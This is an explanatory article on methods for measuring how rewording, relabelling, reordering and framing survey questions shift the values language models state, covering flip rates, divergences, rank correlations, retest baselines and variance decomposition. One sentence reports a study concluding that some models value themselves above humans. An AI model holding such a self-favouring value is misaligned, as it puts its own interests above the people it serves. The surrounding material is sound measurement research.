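# How Paraphrase, Option Labels and Framing Change the Values Language Models State

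## How values are read off a language model, and what should not change them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since the early 2020s, researchers have asked these models questions that pollsters and psychologists ask people, such as how important religion is, whether the rich pay too much tax, or which of two outcomes is better. An *elicited value* is a preference or priority that a researcher infers from a model's answers, whether or not the model holds it in any deeper sense.

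A model's answer can change when a researcher rewords the question, replaces the letters beside the options with numbers, reorders the options, or describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. This is a weakness of the method, because the answer should stay the same if the meaning does. People's answers also change in these ways to some degree.

### The questions

The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' page *World Values Survey (WVS)*. In the questionnaire for 2017 to 2021, the interviewer names six things, from family to religion, and the respondent rates each as very important, rather important, not very important or not at all important in his or her life. The United States file for 2017 holds 2,596 respondents. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, gives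 their answers on leisure time, the third item: 38.8% said very important, 49.5% rather, 10.3% not very and 0.8% not at all, while fourteen people gave no answer. Interviewers must read each question exactly as written, in the set order, and must not rephrase or clarify it.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one sees often) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). The values are arranged in a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement are easy to pursue together, while opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 40-item and 21-item versions, measures these values indirectly.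 Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" is an item for hedonism.

GESIS, a German social-science institute, describes a two-step method for scoring the 21-item version of the portraits. The researcher averages the two or three items for each value, on a scale from 1 to 6, then subtracts the respondent's mean over all items, because some people rate everything high. Someone who averages 4.5 overall and 5.5 on benevolence gets +1.0 for benevolence. Sorting the ten results gives a *value ranking*, the values' order of importance according to the answers.

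Schwartz defends the portraits by arguing that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have never put them into abstract words. This reasoning does not clearly apply to a program. The questionnaire also comes in male and female versions, so Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had to choose between them when they gave the 40 items to 21 models in *Stick to your Role!*. When they had assigned the model no character to play, they used each version half the time.

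The Political Compass Test is a popular web questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must answer each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the test has no neutral option. This makes every item a *forced choice*, a question that requires one of the listed options and allows no neutral answer.

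Forced choice takes its barest form when there are only two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They also ran each pair with the two outcomes swapped, and pooled the counts. To turn thousands of such choices into one scale they fitted a Thurstonian model, an old tool of psychological measurement. It gives every outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To compare $x$ with $y$, it divides the gap between their averages by the standard deviation of the difference:

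$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The probability that $x$ wins is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If $x$'s average is higher by 1 and the two variances add to 1, $x$ should win about 84% of the time. The closer the fitted probabilities are to the observed ones, the more coherent the model's choices are.

Researchers now use answers of these kinds to draw conclusions about models' values and politics. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used the 40 portraits to compare American and Chinese models and reported that their value profiles converge. Auditors of political bias have used the Political Compass. Röttger and colleagues found twelve articles that had applied it to a language model by February 2024, all of which tested some version of GPT-3.5. Mazeika and colleagues made the largest claims, concluding from pairwise choices that value systems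 have emerged in AI models and that in some cases the models value themselves above humans. If swapping two option letters can reverse an answer, any such finding partly reflects the wording and layout of the questionnaire.

### From output to answer

A person answers a survey question by ticking a box, but with a language model the researcher has to decide what counts as the answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines three common ways to do this.

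All three start from the same machinery. A model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. One way to read an answer is to stop right after the question and look only at the scores for the *option labels*, the symbols that name the options, such as A, B, C and D. If their scores are $l_1$ to $l_4$, the probability of option $i$ is

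$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

Reading the answer from the probabilities of the four option letters is exact and takes little compute, but it can mislead. The formula scales those probabilities to total 100%, even if the model gave the letters almost no probability and was about to write "As an AI, I have no opinion". The result can also depend on which tokens are read. The letter A with a space before it is a different token from A without one, and some models, such as Bloomz, give a higher probability to the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that reading one set of tokens instead of the other could change the chosen answer on more than half of the questions.

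The researcher can instead score the whole answer text, for example "A. Very important". The usual measure is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, which is lower for text to which the model gives higher probability. Each option gets a share proportional to $1/\text{perplexity}$. Averaging per token keeps "Not at all important" from scoring lower merely because it is longer.

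The third method is to have the model write a reply, record which option it chose, and repeat. If it chooses "Rather important" in 7 of 10 replies, that option gets 0.7. When a reply contains no valid option, Shen and colleagues divide it equally among all the options. Repeated sampling is the closest of the three methods to what a user sees. It is often the only one available for closed models such as ChatGPT, because their makers do not release the full token probabilities. With all three methods, changes in the prompt can still change the answers.

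Sampling brings in one more setting, the *temperature*. Before choosing the next token, the software divides every score by a number $T$, so that the probabilities become

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 10%. A temperature of 0.7 reduces that to about 4%, so the option has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples, the figure that Shen and colleagues give for this common setting. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59%. Röttger and colleagues ran their tests at zero to make the replies repeatable. But at zero, a model split 51 to 49 looks the same as one split 99 to 1, although a slight change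 could reverse only the first model's answer.

### The invariance principle

Researchers judge these answers by *invariance*, the rule from decision theory that equivalent descriptions of a choice should yield the same preference. It is one of a few rules of rational choice on which expected utility theory rests. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank four of these rules by how hard they are to reject. Theorists have often challenged cancellation, the rule that a choice should ignore any state of the world in which both options give the same result. Transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) is open to question. Dominance, the rule that one should take an option that is never worse and sometimes better, seems essential, and so does invariance. Tversky and Kahneman remark that invariance is so basic that theorists usually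 assume it without stating it.

Whether rewording a question should leave a model's stated values unchanged depends on whether the two wordings are equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions of a decision as equivalent if the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as versions of the same problem. Nobody has an independent view of what a language model would accept on reflection. One could ask it, but its answer could also depend on how the question is worded. In practice, researchers judge equivalence themselves.

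People break the rule too, most famously when the same outcome is described once as lives saved and once as lives lost. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* distinguishes failures of *description invariance*, where a preference changes with the wording of the options, from failures of *procedure invariance*, where it changes with the method of asking. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between a bet with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of those who had chosen the likely small win, 87% put the higher price on the other bet. Slovic reads such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference while answering. A model's failure on the same sort of test therefore shows that a single way of asking is a poor guide to its values. It does not show that the model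 has no values, unless the same failures show that people have none.

### Which changes keep the meaning

A *surface change* alters the prompt without changing the question's meaning, so it should not change the answer. In a plain form, the leisure item reads "How important is leisure time in your life?", followed by the options A. Very important, B. Rather important, C. Not very important and D. Not at all important, one to a line, and a request for one letter. The *prompt template* is everything in the prompt except the question itself (instruction, layout, option list, answer request). The table lists changes in order, from those that best fit the definition of a surface change to the most debatable.

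| Change | The leisure item afterwards | Where the meaning could slip |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The options run along one line | Hardly anywhere |
| Label renaming | 1, 2, 3, 4 replace A, B, C, D | Numbers can suggest an amount |
| Option order | "Not at all important" comes first | Labels may change owners on the way |
| Paraphrase | "How much does leisure time matter to you?" | Near-synonyms differ in shade |
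| Answer format | A rating from 1 to 10, or a fifth option, "It depends" | New answers become possible |
| Gain-loss frame | A new job "leaves you 20 of your 30 free hours" or "costs you 10 of your 30 free hours" | Same facts, but "costs" may sound like a warning |

Changing the option labels is among the safer changes, but it still needs care because labels on a rating scale can carry meaning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that the numbers on such a scale track the strength of the options. GESIS's scale for the portraits runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), so a reader who takes a high number for strong agreement will interpret the answers in reverse.

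The effects of option order and labels are also easy to confuse. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) varies them separately. Applied to the leisure item, its relabelling would keep "Very important" at the top but change its label from A to 1, and its reordering would move "Very important" down the list without changing its label. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reverses the options but still numbers them upwards from 1. "Very important" would then be both last and labelled 4, so either change could explain a different answer.

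Layout and wording can be confounded in a similar way. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer as particular survey respondents, using a casual prompt with a narrative profile and a formal prompt with a structured one. To separate the effects of wording and layout, the study also tested casual wording with the structured profile and formal wording with the narrative one. Even then, the grammatical person changed along with the wording.

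A *paraphrase* rewords a question or instruction while keeping its meaning, which takes effort. When Schwartz's questionnaires are translated, he has someone who has not seen the original translate the result back into English. He typically needed three or more rounds before he authorised a version. Few researchers check a reworded prompt this carefully, so a changed answer may sometimes reflect a small but real change in the question.

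A change caused by the answer format is harder to call superficial. *Mind the Gap* (2026) set 16 values against each other in pairs, and in one setting added two options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide". A model does not contradict itself if it picks A when it must choose and "Depends" when that option is available. Picking A under one format and B under the other is harder to reconcile, and is a failure of procedure invariance in Slovic's sense.

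*Gain-loss framing* means describing the same outcome by what is kept or by what is lost. The leisure item must be rewritten as a choice about a job before it can be framed this way. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so by Tversky and Kahneman's standard the preference should be too. The table lists this frame last because ordinary speakers choose between "leaves" and "costs" for a reason, which a listener may infer.

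Unlike these changes, a change of context can reasonably change a model's answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses one set of prompts that put the questions to the model directly and another that tell it to answer as an average American adult would have in a given year. These are different questions, so different answers are not a fault. The same applies to a new audience or task. A model that helps a burnt-out nurse plan a week may sensibly rank leisure higher than it does in a bare questionnaire. Schwartz similarly allows that people's priorities at work or with family may vary around their general ones.

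Not every change in context should change a model's answers. Kovač and colleagues had models chat about an unrelated topic, such as a joke or a chess opening, before giving them the portraits. They wanted the answers to change when they told the model to be Gandalf, but not after a chat about chess. Stability alone is not enough. Shen and colleagues imagine a scoring method that gives every option the same probability whatever the question, which would be perfectly stable but worthless as a measure of values.

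## Measuring how far answers and rankings move

A change in the prompt can alter the answer a model chooses, the probabilities it assigns to the options, the score for a value, or the ranking of a set of values. Each kind of change has its own measures, and the same experiment can show a large effect on one measure and a small effect on another.

### Answers and their probabilities

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose chosen answer changes between two versions of a prompt. If $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$ under the first version and $a_i'$ the answer under the second, the flip rate over $N$ questions is

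$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_i'],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Shen and colleagues call this the mismatch rate. They count the most probable option as the answer or, when the model writes replies, the option it chooses most often.

The flip rate compares two versions of a prompt. For more than two, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses prompt agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. If four out of five prompts produce "very important", agreement is 0.8. The models in that study judged whether a scenario encouraged or discouraged each of Schwartz's ten values, and how strongly. Their answers to different prompts mostly matched on direction but differed more on strength. A flip rate therefore depends on how finely the answer options are divided.

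The flip rate also depends on how close the choice was to begin with. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's output has really changed, but the flip rate stays at zero because the answer is still "yes". A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly matters, but it counts as a full flip.

To register shifts of both sizes, researchers compare the whole distributions. Let $P(k)$ be the probability of option $k$ under the original prompt and $Q(k)$ its probability under the changed one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

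$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on which prompt's distribution comes first in the formula. If the probabilities of two options go from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.33 bits, but for the reverse change it is 0.45 bits. If an option appears under the original prompt but never under the changed one, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This can easily happen when the probabilities are estimated from a few dozen replies.

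The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes small changes look larger, so a divergence of 0.09 becomes a distance of 0.30. The table gives the flip and the divergence for three changes on a question with two options.

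| Probability of the first option | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.90 → 0.60 | No | 0.091 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 |

Only the smallest of the three changes flips the answer. Shen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Most of the plain text-completion models they tested had higher flip rates than the versions trained to follow instructions, but lower Jensen-Shannon distances. The text-completion models gave the options closer probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change the top option. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergences reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than chance. Calculating the divergences, however, requires the model's probabilities or, for closed models, many repeated replies.

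Even with repeated replies, random variation can look like an effect of the prompt. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 World Values Survey questions, 25 times for each version of the prompt. They called an answer fully robust if the KL divergence was exactly zero, meaning that the 25 replies split in exactly the same way before and after the change. On average, Llama-3.2-1B was fully robust on fewer than 5% of questions, while Llama-3.3-70B was often fully robust on more than half. But a model that chooses between two options with probabilities of 60% and 40% would produce the same split in two batches of 25 only about 12% of the time, even with an identical prompt. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models also gave more varied answers to an identical prompt, so part of the gap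 between small and large models may be randomness. Separating this randomness from the effect of changing the prompt requires a *retest baseline*, the flip rate when the identical prompt is asked again.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the options along the scale. On the leisure item, a move from "Very important" to "Rather important" counts as much as a move to "Not at all important". The earth mover's distance, which Shen and colleagues use to compare models with human respondents, does account for order. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves along the scale, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability from "Very important" to "Rather important" gives a distance of 1, while moving it to "Not at all important" gives 3.

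The measures so far also don't show direction. If a rewording pushes half the answers up and half down, the flip rate and the divergences can be the same as if it had pushed them all up. Yang and colleagues therefore also use regression to estimate a signed effect. They had Qwen3-32B guess from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase of similar size did. Yet changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a consistent bias that was usually too small to reverse a guess.

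### Scores

A common measure of how much a value's score varies is the coefficient of variation. It divides the standard deviation $s$ of the score across prompts by its mean $\bar{x}$:

$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{x}} \times 100\%.$$

*Knowing But Not Doing* had five language models each revise its prompts and calculated the coefficient over the five versions. It averaged 9.3% for the 40 portraits and 2.5% when the models chose between courses of action in everyday dilemmas. For a portrait score of 4 out of 6, 9.3% is a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. Variation of that size could reorder two values that lie 0.2 points apart but would rarely reorder two that lie 2 points apart, and the coefficient doesn't take these gaps into account.

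The coefficient is also meaningful only for scales with a meaningful zero. A score of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a coefficient of 10%. If the researcher renumbers the same six options from 0 to 5, the score becomes 3 and the coefficient 13%, although no answer has changed. When the average score is near zero, the coefficient can become very large. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models eleven psychological questionnaires at several temperatures. DeepSeek-R1's scores did not vary at all on half of the scales, but its highest coefficient was 223.6%. Some of the largest coefficients in the study came from scales with very low average scores, such as depression. The coefficient is also useless for value scores from which the respondent's own mean has been subtracted, because those scores lie around zero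 and some are negative.

Cohen's $d$ measures the change in an average score. It is the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, so a $d$ of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation. In studies of people, the standard deviation reflects differences between participants. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave a model the same questionnaire with 50 different orders of the answer options and treated each order as a participant. They consider this analogy sound but imperfect. If a model's answers barely depend on option order, though, the standard deviation is very small, and even a modest shift gives a very large $d$. A model can therefore have a larger $d$ than people do even when its average score moves no further on the rating scale.

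### Rankings

Many claims about a model's values are really about order, for instance that it puts benevolence above power. Two rank correlations are in common use. Both are 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's correlation depends on how far each value moves. If $d_i$ is the number of places that value $i$ moves and there are $n$ values without ties, it is

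$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation counts pairs. If $C$ pairs of values keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose a model ranks five values A, B, C, D, E, and after a rewording it ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four values have each moved by one place, so the squared moves add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Of the ten pairs, only A–B and D–E have reversed, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Both numbers correctly suggest that most of the ranking survived, but the model's most important value has changed from A to B. The table compares this outcome with two others.

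| Ranking after the change | Spearman | Kendall | Is A still first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| A, C, B, E, D | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B, C, D, E, A | 0.0 | 0.2 | No |

The first two rows have identical correlations, so readers can't tell from either coefficient whether the top value changed. In the third row, A drops from first to last while the other four keep their order. This lowers Spearman's correlation more than the other coefficient because Spearman's squares the distance each value moves.

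Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, found the same gap in practice, for prompts rather than values. They ranked 20 prompts by how well Mistral-7B solved school mathematics problems with each, once on each of five random sets of 200 problems. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from two sets averaged 0.88, but only two of the ten pairs of sets agreed on the best prompt. Poor prompts consistently ranked low, but the good ones had similar scores and kept changing places. Values with nearly equal scores should also change places. Du and colleagues therefore also report top-$k$ overlap, the share of the first $k$ places that two rankings fill with the same items, in any order. In the worked example, this overlap is 0 for the first place and 1 for the first two.

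An average correlation can also hide large individual moves. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B ranked 15 countries on various traits in different deployment contexts. On the subjective traits, the average Spearman correlation between contexts was 0.92 and the average country moved about one place, but the largest move was six places.

Rankings can also stay the same when every answer changes. Suppose the five values in the example have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, and a new prompt raises each by one point. The flip rate is 100%, and both rank correlations are exactly 1. Subtracting the model's mean rating for each prompt would remove the shift. A researcher who only wants to know which values the model ranks highest can ignore such a change, but it matters to one who wants to compare the model's ratings with those of human respondents. The ranking can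 change if a rating is already at the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, A would stay at 5 and B would rise to tie with it.

A correlation also needs to be compared with chance. For ten values, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a correlation of 0.3 is weak evidence that the rankings are related at all. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, uses Kendall's $W$, which measures agreement among any number of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average for $m$ random rankings is $1/m$. With two rankings, a $W$ of 0.5 therefore means no agreement beyond chance, and a $W$ of 0.9 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only 0.8.

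### Two kinds of stability

Psychologists who track people's values over the years measure two kinds of stability, and Kovač and colleagues applied both to language models. *Rank-order stability* is how consistently respondents keep their order on one value, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. *Ipsative stability* is how consistently one respondent's values keep their order, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Researchers usually measure both with Spearman correlations. For rank-order stability, they rank the models on one value under each prompt and correlate the two rankings. For ipsative stability, they rank one model's values under each prompt and correlate those rankings. With more than two prompts, Kovač and colleagues average the correlations over all pairs of prompts.

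Either kind can fail without the other. Suppose model X rates tradition 3 and benevolence 4, while model Y rates them 2 and 3.

| Effect of the new prompt | X: tradition, benevolence | Y: tradition, benevolence | Order of the models | Order of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every tradition rating | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | Kept | Reversed |
| Adds 2 to both of Y's ratings | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | Reversed | Kept |

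A claim that one model cares more about tradition than another depends on rank-order stability, while a claim about what a single model puts first depends on ipsative stability. Kovač and colleagues had a model play different fictional characters and found that, as the chats grew longer, each character's own ranking of values stayed about as stable as before, but the ranking of the characters on a given value became less stable.

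Rank-order stability is not very informative unless the respondents differ. When several models have almost the same score on a value, tiny changes can reorder them, so a low correlation may only reflect how similar they are. People's rankings are not perfectly stable either. In a panel of adults, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* found an average rank-order correlation of 0.53 between 2008 and 2009 and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Those figures reflect some real changes in people's values over the years, whereas a model has no time to change between two wordings of a prompt.

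### When the answer ought to change

A method can pass most of these tests without measuring anything. Shen and colleagues imagine one that assigns equal probability to every option. On a four-option item it always returns 25% for each, so both divergences are zero. The flip rate is also zero if a fixed rule breaks the ties. Every value gets the same score every time, so the coefficient of variation is zero. Only the rank correlations reveal the problem, because they are undefined when all the values tie.

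Real models can appear stable merely because they give the same response to every question. When Kovač and colleagues compared the stability of models in 2023, they therefore included only those that had responded better to instructions to hold particular values.

A *positive control* guards against this by making a change that should alter the answer. For example, the researcher can reverse the meaning of the hedonism portrait, so that having a good time is unimportant to the person described. A model that rated the original "very much like me" should then move towards the other end of the scale. Its new rating need not be the exact opposite, since someone can find both descriptions a poor fit. But a model that agrees equally with both versions is not responding to their meaning. Yang and colleagues used such a control on medical cases, swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether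 the patient was male.

If a model changes 5% of its answers after a paraphrase and 90% after a reversal, its stability under paraphrase is informative. If it changes only 8% after the reversal, it is probably ignoring the content of the questions. The control also tests the measure, since a statistical test that cannot detect a reversal, perhaps because there are too few questions, would not detect the effect of a paraphrase either.

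In a less strict check, Shen and colleagues told models which country to answer for and looked at whether the answers moved closer to that country's survey results. The answers moved closer in every model and for all three ways of reading them, except in the written replies of Llama-3.2-3B. The models whose answers moved most in response to the country were not necessarily those whose answers moved most when only the prompt's format changed, so researchers have to measure the two effects separately.

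## Separating sampling noise from the effect of the prompt

Suppose a model picks the first of two options 70% of the time. If a researcher asks it the same question twice in the same words, the two answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. Now suppose the researcher rewords a hundred questions like this one, asks the original and the reworded version once each, and sees 42 answers flip. The rewording may have had no effect, since about as many answers would have flipped if the researcher had just asked the original questions again.

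### The retest baseline

A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the retest baseline, which differs a lot between models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models psychological questionnaires in which three items appeared twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of cases, a baseline flip rate of 29.5%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 97.5%, and Luna 85.6%. A paraphrase that flipped 10% of answers would therefore be a clear effect in Sonnet 4.5, where the baseline is 1.2%, but less than the ordinary variation in Luna, where it is 14.4%.

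Researchers also have to measure the baseline the same way they measure flips. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. They compared these rates with a noise floor of 8.3% and concluded that the small edits mostly fall within it. But their noise floor is the share of cases where three runs of the original story disagreed, whereas a flip is one new verdict that differs from the majority of those runs. Three runs have more chances to disagree, so the noise floor is too high for this comparison. If only two verdicts are plausible in each case, the matching baseline is between a third and two-thirds of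 the three-run figure, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. The small edits therefore probably did flip some verdicts, though far fewer than the change in point of view.

If the model picks the first option with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under the other, subtracting the average of their two retest baselines from the expected flip rate between the wordings leaves exactly $(p_1-p_2)^2$.

| Probability of the first option | Flip rate between wordings | Baseline, original | Baseline, reworded | Flip rate minus average baseline |
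|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 70% → 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 4 points |
| 70% → 90% | 34% | 42% | 18% | 4 points |

In the last row, the rewording shifted the model's answers by 20 points, but the flip rate is lower than the original wording's baseline because the model answers more consistently under the new wording. A researcher who retested only the original wording would miss the effect. The flip rate is also insensitive to shifts in general, because the shift is squared, so 20 points add only 4 points to the rate. With enough repeats, it is better to compare the two proportions directly.

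With few repeats, the proportions are themselves misleading, because a measure of the spread between prompts counts chance differences as a prompt effect. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, using models that judge which of two answers is better. They labelled copies of a single prompt as if they were different prompts, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two repeats, the usual estimate for a Qwen model was 0.041, measured as a probability of disagreement. A corrected estimate, which uses agreement between separate replies to remove the inflation, was −0.005. In another comparison, with four repeats, Qwen3.6 seemed to depend on the prompt more than Gemma-3 did, but after the correction it was less dependent than Gemma-3.

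Averages over many answers change much less on a retest than individual answers do, because random errors partly cancel. Luna changed 14.4% of its individual answers on the retest, but its average moved by 0.001, while the differences under study were 0.26 to 0.31. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its baseline prompts and found that average choice rates on a triage test drifted by 1.1 percentage points. Adding an influence to the prompt moved them by 15.0 points. Researchers should therefore measure retest noise in the same statistic they report, whether that is an average or the share of individual answers that flip.

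### Splitting the variance

A retest shows how much noise there is, but not how many wordings and repeats a study needs. To work that out, researchers split the variance of the answers into its sources, using generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. An essay's mark, for example, depends on the essay, who marks it and when. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much each source contributes and to predict how dependable the marks would be with more examiners or occasions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, adapts the theory to ratings by language models.

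For one model answering several questions under several prompts, the rating of question $i$ under prompt $k$ on repeat $r$ is

$$X_{ikr} = \mu + q_i + p_k + (qp)_{ik} + e_{ikr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{qp}^2 + \sigma_e^2.$$

A model might rate the importance of family, leisure, religion and other values. The question variance $\sigma_q^2$ comes from real differences between its ratings, such as rating family higher than leisure. The prompt variance $\sigma_p^2$ comes from prompts that raise or lower all the ratings together. The interaction $\sigma_{qp}^2$ arises when a prompt affects ratings differently, for example by raising leisure but lowering religion, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variation between repeats of the same question under the same prompt. Of the two prompt terms,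 only the interaction can change how the model ranks the values.

For a single question, the prompt's general effect and its interaction with that question merge into one prompt variance, $\sigma_P^2$. If the researcher asks the question in $K$ paraphrases and repeats each one $R$ times, the error variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KR}.$$

More repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose the prompt variance is 0.25, the sampling variance is 1, and the researcher can make 100 calls to the model.

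| Paraphrases × repeats | Prompt part | Sampling part | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |

Although the sampling variance is four times the prompt variance, asking one prompt 100 times gives an error variance more than seven times that of asking ten prompts ten times each. The repeats give a precise estimate for that one wording, but it may differ from the average across wordings. Asking 100 paraphrases once each gives the lowest error, but a single reply to each isn't enough to tell how much of the spread comes from the prompts and how much from sampling. Two replies to each paraphrase are enough. In practice, the work of writing and checking paraphrases probably limits how many can be used, and ten already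 give most of the reduction in error.

The formula treats the paraphrases as a random draw from all acceptable wordings, which is a strong assumption. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide prompt variance and that paraphrases that change the task inflate it. Kishore therefore recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before data collection starts.

Repeated runs of one prompt can agree closely even when ratings vary across prompts and models. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 texts by three models. Five runs of the same model and prompt have a typical reliability of 0.93 out of 1, but the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74. This coefficient is the variance due to real differences between the texts, divided by that variance plus the variance from error that changes how the texts rank. Here, that error includes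 differences between prompts and models. Repeating one prompt five times raises the coefficient to 0.78, while using four prompts once each raises it to 0.84. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures don't describe any real model.

The shares of variance due to the prompt and to sampling depend on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For fluency, the prompt accounts for 4% and sampling for 34%. There is no reason to expect one ratio to hold for all questions about values either.

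### How much of a cultural position is noise

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map places countries on two axes according to their people's answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers have put language models on the same map and drawn conclusions about which cultures the models resemble. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether those positions can be distinguished from noise. They separated the variation caused by sampling from the variation caused by wording, which they say an earlier study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell treated as a single kind of instability.

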